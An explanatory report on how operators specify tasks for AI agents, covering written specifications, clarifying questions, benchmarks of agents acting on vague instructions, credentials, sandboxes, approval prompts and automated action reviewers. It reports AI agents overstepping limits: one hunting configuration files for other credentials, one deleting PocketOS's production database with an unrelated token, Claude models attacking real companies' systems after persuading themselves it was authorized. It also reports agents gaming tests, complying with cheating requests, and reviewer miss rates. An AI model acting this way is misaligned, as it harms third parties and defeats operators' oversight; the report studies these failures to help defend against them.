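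The low figure for goals may exaggerate the effect, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. Turning the dial at random would have produced 14% honesty, almost exactly the observed result. However, people did not choose at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent by choosing "maximize profit", compared with the one in seven expected by chance. Köbis and colleagues also found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. The direction of the effect is therefore convincing, but its size probably depends on how many dishonest options each method offers. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents.

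In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human helper and a language model. They said about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is similar to the result for explicit rules and far below the result for the dial. Outside raters put the figure at 40%. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

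The helpers' behavior differed more than the instructions they received. Both people and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, followed honest instructions over 96% of the time. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, but people complied only 42% of the time, although they could earn a bonus for doing what they were told. In a second task, about declaring income for tax, GPT-4 complied with instructions to cheat fully 61% of the time and people 26%. Newer models may comply at quite different rates.

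This is another reason for operators to write down the limits as well as the goal. Few people would type "delete databases even if colleagues are using them", but "cut the bill as much as possible" could lead an agent to do that. Deployers also influence what operators ask for through the controls they design. A slider that runs from "careful" to "maximum savings" makes it easy not to think about how the savings will harm other people.

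### Stating tasks for AI agents

An AI agent accepts ordinary language, so an operator can use all five of Miller's methods without special software. Nobody has to build a tree of tasks for every kind of work first, which would have been a large part of the work of setting up Playbook. But the operator loses the fixed meanings that the tree provided. In Playbook, a task means the same thing to the operator and the planner because both use the same model. An agent has no such fixed meaning for "old" or "test" and may interpret them differently in two runs of the same job. Four practices can restore some of the shared understanding.

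#### Written specifications

A specification is a written description of the result and its limits, which the agent receives before it starts. For the databases, it could combine an intent statement with several of Miller's methods:

- Purpose: reduce the storage bill without losing anything that a colleague needs.
- End state: every database on the test server has a named owner and somebody has opened it in the past 180 days.
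- Steps: search, tell the owners, switch off, wait 90 days, delete.
- Always: make a backup before deleting anything.
- Never: change anything outside the test server, or delete customer records.
- Priorities: if it is unclear whether somebody needs a database, keep it.

Parts of this specification conflict. The agent cannot reach the end state while an unused database with no recorded owner remains, but the priorities may require the agent to keep it. The agent needs to know which line takes precedence, just as the battlefield software needed its statements in the right order. Here the operator could add that the prohibitions come first, then the priorities, then the end state. A longer specification settles more questions but also has more places where its parts can conflict. How the agent should handle an unresolved gap or conflict is a separate problem.

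#### Tests

A test turns part of the goal into something software can check. For example, after the agent switches off the databases, a program could run all the company's nightly reports and list any that fail. This is more precise than "don't break anything", and the agent can use the result to correct its work.

The agent may also treat passing the test as the whole goal and make a failing report pass by removing the line that reads the missing database. The operator can forbid this by adding a constraint, such as "don't change the reports". Tests also cover only the cases that somebody thought of. For example, running the nightly reports won't reveal that the finance team opens a database once a year.

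#### Standing instruction files

Operators can put rules and facts that apply to every job in a file of standing instructions, which the harness adds to the prompt each time. The file might say that the company never deletes financial records, or that databases whose names begin with "demo" belong to the sales team. New employees learn such things from their colleagues over several months, but an agent that starts each job afresh has to be told them every time.

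The study by Köbis and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about how to word such files. They tested written safeguards against cheating, from general encouragement to behave ethically to explicit bans on cheating in the particular task, and placed them in either the system's instructions or the user's message. A forceful ban that named the task and appeared in the user's message worked best, but even that didn't always stop the models from complying with dishonest requests.

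If this finding also applies to ordinary work, "treat data with care" in a standing file would do less than "don't delete the payroll copies" in the request itself. That is a large extrapolation, since the study concerned deliberate cheating and used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have surpassed. Köbis and colleagues point out that specific bans are the hardest safeguard to scale up, because somebody has to write one for each task. An operator could keep general facts in the file and repeat the two or three most important limits in each request. If a mistake would be very serious, the operator should also restrict the agent's permissions, because the agent can still break a written rule.

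#### Plan review

The operator can also ask the agent to write a plan and wait for corrections before it changes anything. This resembles the last steps of Playbook, and it lets the operator catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. If the plan for the databases goes straight from searching to deleting, the operator can add a step for telling the owners.

Playbook's planner checks a plan against the limits in its model, such as fuel, whereas an agent may write a plausible plan that can't work. Playbook also passes the accepted plan to the software that carries it out. An agent's plan is only text in its prompt, and its later tool calls may depart from it. A plan that names each database to be deleted is safer than one that says "delete the unused ones", because the harness can compare each deletion with the list.

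The battalion study suggests that the operator could also use a review to ask the agent what it will do if the plan breaks down. Two questions, modelled on those the company commanders faced, are what it will do if it can't find out who owns a database, and what it will do if the bill falls below the target after ten deletions, with 50 databases still on the list. An answer of "carry on until the list is finished" would show that the agent has taken the list as its goal. A good answer is weaker evidence, since the agent may still act differently when the situation arises, but asking takes only a minute or two.

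A review is worth the time if it prevents enough errors. In the earlier calculation, the agent had a 3% chance of making a serious error that nobody noticed and that wasted 3,000 minutes. A ten-minute review saves time on average if it reduces that chance by more than 10 ÷ 3,000, or about a third of a percentage point. A careful reader who knows the server should easily manage that, but someone who only glances at the plan and agrees to it may not. An operator who repeats the clean-up every few months can also save the corrected plan and reuse it, which spreads the review time over several runs.

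## What to do when an instruction leaves something out

Even a careful specification leaves gaps. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 sessions between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. An agent that reaches a gap can guess and carry on, ask the operator, stop, or sometimes find the answer in its environment. The best choice depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong, how much damage a wrong guess would do, and how good the operator's answer would be.

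### Instructions as evidence

An agent can treat an instruction as its whole objective, or as evidence of what the operator wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops the second approach for robots whose designers state the goal as a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, but she tests it only on dirt and grass, so her formula doesn't cover lava. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive into lava if it later encounters some.

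Inverse reward design works backwards from the formula to the goals Alice might have had. It assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that work well in the places they have in mind:

P(stated formula | true goal) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the robot would do in Alice's test environment, judged by the true goal, if it followed her formula. β is how good a designer Alice is. If β is zero, the robot can learn nothing about her goal from the formula, and the larger β is, the more it can learn. The robot combines this evidence with a starting estimate of how likely each goal is. Since the tests contained no lava, a goal that forbids lava and a goal that ignores it fit Alice's formula equally well. The robot therefore treats both goals as possible, and if it plans cautiously, it drives around the lava. In simulations on a small grid, it did so even when the designer had given it no lava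 detector.

The same reasoning applies to the test databases. Suppose the operator writes "delete the old test databases" while picturing the server as it was last year, when nobody used any database more than two years old. On that server, "delete everything over two years old" and "delete everything over two years old that nobody uses" would have removed the same databases. If a colleague has since started using a three-year-old database, the instruction supports both rules equally, and the agent shouldn't assume the first just because it is closer to the operator's wording.

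Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare interpreting an incomplete instruction to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". But their method requires a list of possible goals and a description of the situation the designer had in mind. An AI agent usually has neither, so it can apply the idea only loosely. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar out of caution may also get little done.

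### When a question is worth asking

An uncertain agent can also consult the operator. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

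Suppose the agent finds a database called "temp2" that looks unused, and there is an 80% chance that nobody needs it. Deleting it saves 10 minutes of work if nobody needs it and adds 60 minutes if somebody does. These numbers are illustrative.

| Choice | Nobody needs it (80%) | Somebody needs it (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | +10 | −60 | −4 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a reliable operator | +10 | 0 | 8, minus the cost of the question |

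The agent would probably be right to delete "temp2", but it should not do so without asking, because the harm from a rare wrong deletion outweighs the small benefit of the more frequent correct ones. Asking is better than leaving the database alone if the question takes less than 8 minutes of the operator's time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the human always decides correctly and questions are free, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever, by the robot's estimate, the action could be either good or bad. Asking beats the next-best choice by the smaller of the average gain from good actions (here 0.8 × 10 = 8) and the average loss from bad ones (0.2 × 60 = 12).

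Real operators make mistakes. If the operator wrongly approves a bad deletion with probability e, asking is worth

8 − (0.2 × 60 × e) = 8 − 12e

before the cost of the question. This reaches zero at e = 2/3. If the question takes two minutes to answer, asking stops being worthwhile at e = 1/2. An operator who approves everything has an e of 1, so asking is worth −4, the same as deleting without asking, and the operator has also lost the two minutes.

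The value of a question also depends on how confident the agent should be, so an overconfident agent may skip the questions that would help most. If the probability that nobody needs "temp2" is 99%, deleting it is worth 9.3 minutes on average, and asking first is worth 9.9 before subtracting the time the question takes. Asking therefore gains only 0.6 minutes, which doesn't justify a two-minute question. But if the agent believes the probability is 99% when it is really 80%, it will delete without asking and lose four minutes on average.

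High stakes can justify a question even when the agent is nearly certain. If a wrong deletion wastes 600 minutes instead of 60, the expected value of deleting at 99% certainty falls to 3.9 minutes. Asking a reliable operator then gains 6 minutes, minus the time the question takes.

In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of the goal and expects the human to make mistakes does better by ignoring the human. Sometimes this is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a badly calibrated agent could treat a competent operator the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that designers need a balance, because too much certainty weakens the robot's reason to defer and too much uncertainty makes it defer so often that it is hardly useful.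 *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a human whose reasoning is limited, and proves that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

### How coding agents handle vague instructions

AI agents don't necessarily make such calculations, but their behavior can be compared with the results. A well-behaved agent should ask before acting more often when it is less sure of the target or when a mistake would do more damage.

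Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested both in July 2026 with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. It has 69 families of tasks from the everyday running of software systems, such as deleting an expired file or restarting a service. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool. For each one, the researchers wrote a fully explicit instruction and varied three things:

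- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the target, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects (four levels)
- how far the damage from a mistake would spread, from a contained system to a shared or live one (two levels).

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across a task's versions. The agents ran in isolated containers and could execute commands without approval. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had done the intended thing, touched the wrong object, or changed more than necessary. A run counted as a "safe success" only if the agent did the intended thing and nothing else.

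The researchers tested five set-ups, mostly with small models. Three ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness. The other two ran Haiku in Anthropic's Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex.

| What became vaguer or riskier | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe success among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Intended action | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
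| Possible damage | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

When instructions described the target most vaguely, agents still acted in about six runs out of ten, and nearly always did something wrong. They touched the wrong object in 75.1% of those runs, compared with 9.6% when the instruction named the target. Vague wording about the action did less harm, probably because an agent that knows which object the operator means can often work out what to do with it.

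The stakes made almost no difference to whether agents acted. This is the clearest departure from the calculation, but the test may exaggerate it because only the wording of the instruction changed. An agent that inspected the system would have found the same files in the "dangerous" version as in the safe one.

The study's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary, but this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%, which is a better guide to how often an instruction leads to a violation. The higher range shows how often the agent violated a boundary when it acted.

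DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe success across all runs (36.8%), but also the highest rate of violations, because it acted 83% of the time. A company that chose an agent by counting completed tasks would have picked the one that committed violations most often.

When agents didn't act, they asked a question or stopped after an analysis or a trial run, and almost never refused outright. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. How often a model asked also varied with the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under Codex but 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this separately.

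The agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something concrete to ask, such as which of three databases the operator means. A warning that the server is shared doesn't identify a missing fact.

Larger or newer models may do better, and operators who approve each action would prevent some of the mistakes. The agents also received no answers to their questions in the benchmark, so it measures how often they asked but not whether asking would have led them to the right action.

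### Missing goals, facts and limits

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a later benchmark that covers newer models and a different set of gaps. It takes 48 tasks and makes the goal, the context (facts such as which data to use) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. It tests five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses, with seven versions of each task and three attempts at each version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

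| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both | Estimated gain from answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | +24.1 points |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | +9.6 points |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | +3.2 points |

When an instruction left out the goal or necessary facts, most agents failed to finish the task. When it left out the constraints, they finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but broke the unstated limits in over 95% of runs. This scoring is a little unfair, because the benchmark scored agents on rules that nobody had told them. However, operators will also judge agents by rules that seemed too obvious to write down.

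The last column estimates how the agents would have performed if somebody had answered their questions. Nobody did, so the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete instruction. This assumes a perfect answer and no disruption from asking. Even with these generous assumptions, questions barely helped with missing constraints, because agents rarely asked about them. That is probably because, unlike a missing goal, a missing constraint doesn't stop the work. If the operator forgets to write "keep the payroll copies", the agent can delete them without noticing a gap.

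### Looking for the answer before asking

Operators don't need to answer every question themselves. In the sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed, agents could have inferred from the project itself 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. Sometimes the operator doesn't know the answer. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user whose customers' payments keep timing out tells an agent to make the system try again. Most of the timed-out payments went through, so trying again would charge people twice. The user doesn't know this, but the agent could find it in the records.

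Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covered at most two of them, and the agent could find the rest in the code, the records or test runs. Eight leading models met all five requirements on the first attempt 53 to 67 percentage points less often than they did with complete instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 64.1% with complete instructions and 10.9% without them.

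The study also told models either to follow the user's words as a complete specification or to treat them as evidence and investigate. Given the same opening instructions, models with the second prompt met a share of requirements 16 to 34 percentage points higher. Treating instructions as evidence therefore helps even agents that make no explicit calculation about goals, although they still did much worse than with complete instructions.

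In 21 of 100 failed runs the researchers examined, the agent ran a test whose output showed the problem but never fixed it. Having the agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate for any of the three models tested. But nobody corrected those plans, so this isn't evidence against having an operator review them.

An agent that investigates may also find reasons to do more than the operator asked. For deletions, a sensible rule is that the agent can use evidence it finds to delete less than it was asked to, but not more. If the log shows that somebody opened "temp2" yesterday, the agent can leave it alone without asking. If it finds 30 abandoned databases on another server, it should only report them.

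### When in the job to ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a job. The researchers removed information from tasks and supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the results depend only on when it arrived. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on two of the three benchmarks. It leaves out the third, which was so hard that timing made little visible difference.

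| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools: goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Using online tools: input data | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Repairing code: goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Repairing code: input data | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Early answers were best throughout. In the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 50% most of the benefit was gone. The groups were small (18 to 28 combinations of task and model), so differences of a few points mean little.

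According to the abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. The code repair results contradict this, since even information that arrived at 90% improved the results in both rows. Late information probably helped because an agent can rewrite code. In the researchers' model, an answer loses value in proportion to the work that already depends on the missing information, because that work can't be undone. If the agent asks what "old" means after permanently deleting 30 of 60 databases, the answer can prevent at most half the damage, but it could still prevent all of it if the agent has only switched them off.

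When agents decided for themselves when to ask questions, they often asked too late or not at all. In 100 sessions per model, all with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but that label is debatable because every instruction had a gap, even if some gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, so asking often didn't guarantee success. All three models are now several versions old.

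### The cost of too many questions

If the database agent asks about all 60 databases and each question takes two minutes, the operator spends 120 minutes answering. In the earlier calculation, that was enough time to do the whole job by hand. Frequent questions may also make the operator answer less carefully. Users of Claude Code already approve 93% of its permission prompts. If constant interruptions raise e from 0.1 to 0.5, the value of a question about "temp2" falls from 6.8 minutes to 2, which is how long it takes to answer.

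Some agents need more exchanges than others to get the same information. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed details from programming problems and gave eleven coding agents scripted answers to their questions. The most efficient agent obtained a missing detail after 1.5 exchanges on average, and the least efficient after 2.4. Vague questions are one cause of such differences. An agent that asks "Can you tell me more about the databases?" may need several follow-ups, but one that asks "Does anyone still use temp2?" probably won't.

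An agent should therefore ask only when the answer could change what it does, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained one to do this. They give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would reveal something about the traveler but wouldn't help with the choice, whereas asking when they need to arrive could settle it. The training works as follows:

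1. Pause at a point in a conversation where the agent could ask something.
2. Run several continuations in which it asks a particular question, and several in which it proceeds in its own way. The simulated user has the same hidden goal in all of them.
3. Subtract the average result of proceeding from the average result of asking. The difference is the value of the question.
4. Train a small predictor to estimate this value, and train the agent itself on the same results.
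5. Repeat, because a question may become more or less useful as the agent improves.

After training, the system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, it had the best average score in all ten test settings. Its success rate at travel planning was 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next-best method and 26.7% for the untrained model. Its judgments about whether an instruction needed a question were correct 84% of the time, up from 66% before training.

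An agent can be trained to ask questions, but these results may not carry over to real work. In seven of the ten settings, the system beat the next-best method by less than three points. The users were simulated, and the system chose from a fixed list of possible questions. It accounts for the time an interruption takes only if the benchmark does, so a deployer would have to add a realistic penalty for using the operator's time. Otherwise, the agent will ask a question that takes ten minutes to answer even if the answer saves only one minute.

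### Practical rules for operators

Operators can't retrain the agent, but they can reduce the number of gaps and decide in advance how it should handle the rest.

- Name the exact target. "Delete test_orders_2023 on the test server" leaves much less to guess than "delete the old orders database". Ji and colleagues call this the cheapest remedy a user has.
- Write down the limits, even obvious ones, because the agent is unlikely to ask about them. It helps to imagine the agent finishing the job perfectly and ask what could still make a colleague angry.
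- Tell the agent what to look up, such as the date of last use, and what to ask, such as whether the finance team needs a database for the next audit.
- Have it ask everything in one message before the first permanent change. The message should name each doubtful database and give the evidence for and against deleting it.
- Decide what happens if nobody answers. For deletions, the agent should keep the database and continue with the others, so that one unanswered question doesn't hold up the whole job.
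- Choose a harness that gives the agent a way to ask, and check that it works when the agent runs unattended.
- Require approval for changes to shared settings. In UnderSpecBench, agents did more than necessary in 60–77% of runs on systems that control live services, compared with 14–38% elsewhere. Deleting one database affects one database, but changing the server's rule for deleting old data affects all of them.
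- Ask for a list of the assumptions the agent made. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found that when research agents received incomplete questions, they often filled the gaps from what they had learned in training, without consulting the user. Their reports fitted the users' needs less well, but the citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader who only checked the sources would not have noticed.

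## Granting authority and approving actions

An agent's access can exceed its authority. Access is whatever the agent's tools and passwords make technically possible, while authority covers only the changes that the operator, or whoever else is responsible, has agreed to. An agent working on test databases, for example, may have authority only over the test server, but a password in its settings may open every server the company owns. Because an instruction only describes the work, the agent can still change something it should have left alone, even if the operator wrote the instruction carefully and answered every question about it.

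The operator can close that gap by reducing the agent's access, or can leave access broad and have risky actions checked before they run. Reducing access too far also causes problems, because a blocked agent may look for another way in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

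### Limited credentials

A credential is a string of characters, such as a password or token, that a program presents to show that it has permission. Whoever issues it can often limit it to one system, a few actions or a period of time. The database agent could search with a credential that only allows reading, and use a second one to switch off databases on the test server. The extra work for the operator is mostly preparation, since somebody has to create the credentials, replace them when the job changes, and find out what each one actually permits.

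PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, discovered in April 2026 that one of its tokens permitted far more than anyone there had realized. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers depended on.

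According to an account on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of a system where programmers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Somebody had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production volumes. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. It kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too.

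The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. The company eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, which also warns that some details come from the chatbot's account of what it did, which may be wrong.

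Ji and colleagues rightly cite the case as an example of an underspecified instruction, because the operator meant the agent to stay in staging and the instruction didn't enforce that. But a clearer instruction would have been a weak remedy, because the agent could have ignored or misread "work only in staging". A token that worked only for domains would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent was trying to do. The agent also used a token that nobody had given it for the job. Operators should therefore check what an agent could do with every credential it can find on the machine, and keep at least one backup that none of those credentials can delete.

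### Isolated environments

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can act freely because it can't reach anything outside. The operator could give the database agent a copy of the test server and let it delete anything there. But the copy may not include the colleague's program that reads one of the databases every night, so a wrong deletion could look harmless. Somebody also has to repeat the approved deletions on the real server. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

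A sandbox also can't be relied on to contain a model if it has a gap that nobody knows about. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems. All four happened during security exercises built by the same partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems belonged to the exercise.

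One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and that it was authorized to attack, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

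The false briefing only partly explains the models' behavior. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they acted recklessly. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the same model took unauthorized actions online, although the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet.

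Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything, and believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Still, an operator can easily check the isolation by trying to reach the outside world from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. The operator can also name the systems that belong to the job, even if the agent supposedly can't reach any others.

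### Lists of allowed actions

A harness can also keep a list of actions that run without any check. Claude Code's built-in list contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and users can add their own. For the databases, the operator might allow the agent to list them, look up when each was last used, and switch them off. Deletion would stay off the list, so the harness wouldn't run it without a check.

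If a list of permitted actions is too short, the agent stops constantly for approval, but a list that is too long or uses broad patterns allows actions the operator didn't foresee. For example, permission to delete anything whose name begins with "test_" would also cover "test_payroll_copy". Some entries allow almost anything, such as permission to run any script. Anthropic found that many users had added such entries for convenience, so Claude Code suspends them when it switches to automated review.

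### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets the operator allow or refuse one particular action before it runs. The operator needs no preparation and can consider things that nobody wrote down, such as an audit next week, but must spend time and attention on every prompt.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. Such fatigue is plausible, but the approval rate doesn't measure it, because a careful person would also approve most prompts if most of the agent's proposed actions were harmless.

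In a hypothetical set of 1,000 approval prompts, 50 are for harmful actions. An operator who reads every prompt and judges it correctly approves 950, or 95%. An operator who reads none and rejects 7% at random approves 93%, including about 46 of the 50 harmful ones. The approval rates are almost the same, although the first operator blocks every harmful action and the second blocks hardly any. People also reject prompts for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring to do the job another way.

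To measure attention, a deployer would have to know how many prompts deserved rejection, or plant a few harmful ones, like the busy database on the list of 60. Operators approve 93% of prompts, so the prompts rarely change what happens. An operator has to read about 14 prompts for each rejection, which gives a deployer good reason to look for a method that requires less reading.

### Automated review

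Before Anthropic offered an alternative, users who were tired of prompts could set up a sandbox or switch off permission checks altogether. Auto mode, the alternative, has another AI model review risky actions in the operator's place. It works in these steps:

1. Actions on the allowed list run at once.
2. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the operator can review those later.
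3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model. Its first pass is a quick yes or no that leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the action, the model looks at it again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. If it still objects, the harness blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and turns to the operator. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

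The reviewer mainly decides whether the user authorized an action, which is a narrower question than whether the action would help. Anything the agent chose itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of some code. The agent matched names against a pattern and issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Auto mode would block both actions. It could also block an agent that the database operator told to "delete the old test databases".

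The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to make a bad decision. The September assessment supports this choice. Anthropic tested a monitor that does read a model's reasoning, after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. The auto mode reviewer would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

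Anthropic tested the reviewer on real actions by its employees' agents, on real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| Error | Actions tested | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Let through an overeager action | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Let through an attempt to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

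The second pass removes most of the false alarms but also misses more of the dangerous actions. On a job with 460 tool calls, nearly all of them harmless, the first pass alone would block about 39 by mistake and the full system about two. Anthropic prioritized avoiding mistaken blocks, which makes sense for long jobs but is a questionable default for permanent deletions.

The 17% miss rate is the most important number and the least certain. The reviewer missed about nine of 52 overeager actions, and with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. The test also can't show whether the reviewer does better or worse than a person. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger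 but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier.

The remaining risk depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose they do so once in 1,000 actions. Out of 10,000 actions, the reviewer would stop eight of the ten dangerous ones and also block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. After a false alarm the agent usually just tries again, but this rate would be intolerable if each one interrupted the operator. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise switch off all checks. It calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode where the stakes are high.

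Cursor has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. When it blocks an action, it also sends the reason to the agent first. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it can open files before deciding, because whether a command to run a script is safe depends on what the script contains. But a file can also contain text planted to mislead an AI model, which is one reason Anthropic keeps such material away from its reviewer.

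| | Claude Code's auto mode | Cursor's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewed actions blocked, rightly or wrongly | Not published | About 4% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | Not published |
| Dangerous actions let through | 17% and 5.7% | Not published |
| Chats with an interruption | Not published | About 7% |

The 4% includes justified blocks and the 0.4% doesn't, so the two figures don't show that Cursor's reviewer is ten times as strict. Gomes and McPeak also compare the 7% with the roughly 40% of actions that some enterprise customers used to have blocked, but the 7% is a share of chats, not actions. If each chat contained ten reviewed actions, each with an independent 4% chance of being blocked, about a third of chats would include at least one block. Since only 7% of chats are interrupted, agents would then usually be finding another way after a block without involving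 the user.

That is good for productivity, but a reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt anyone, so without a miss rate nobody outside Cursor can tell how safe this one is. Cursor could measure misses, since it tested the reviewer on 6,122 labeled examples from its own developers' work and on artificial cases involving secrets and live data. It also ran the same cases repeatedly to find those where the reviewer's decision kept changing, which usually meant that its written policy was unclear.

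### Whose instruction prevails

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but it may still receive conflicting instructions from parties with some authority over it. The company that trained the model sets rules, the deployer adds its own, and the operator types a request. For example, a deployer might tell the agent never to delete a database without a backup, while the operator tells it to skip the backups.

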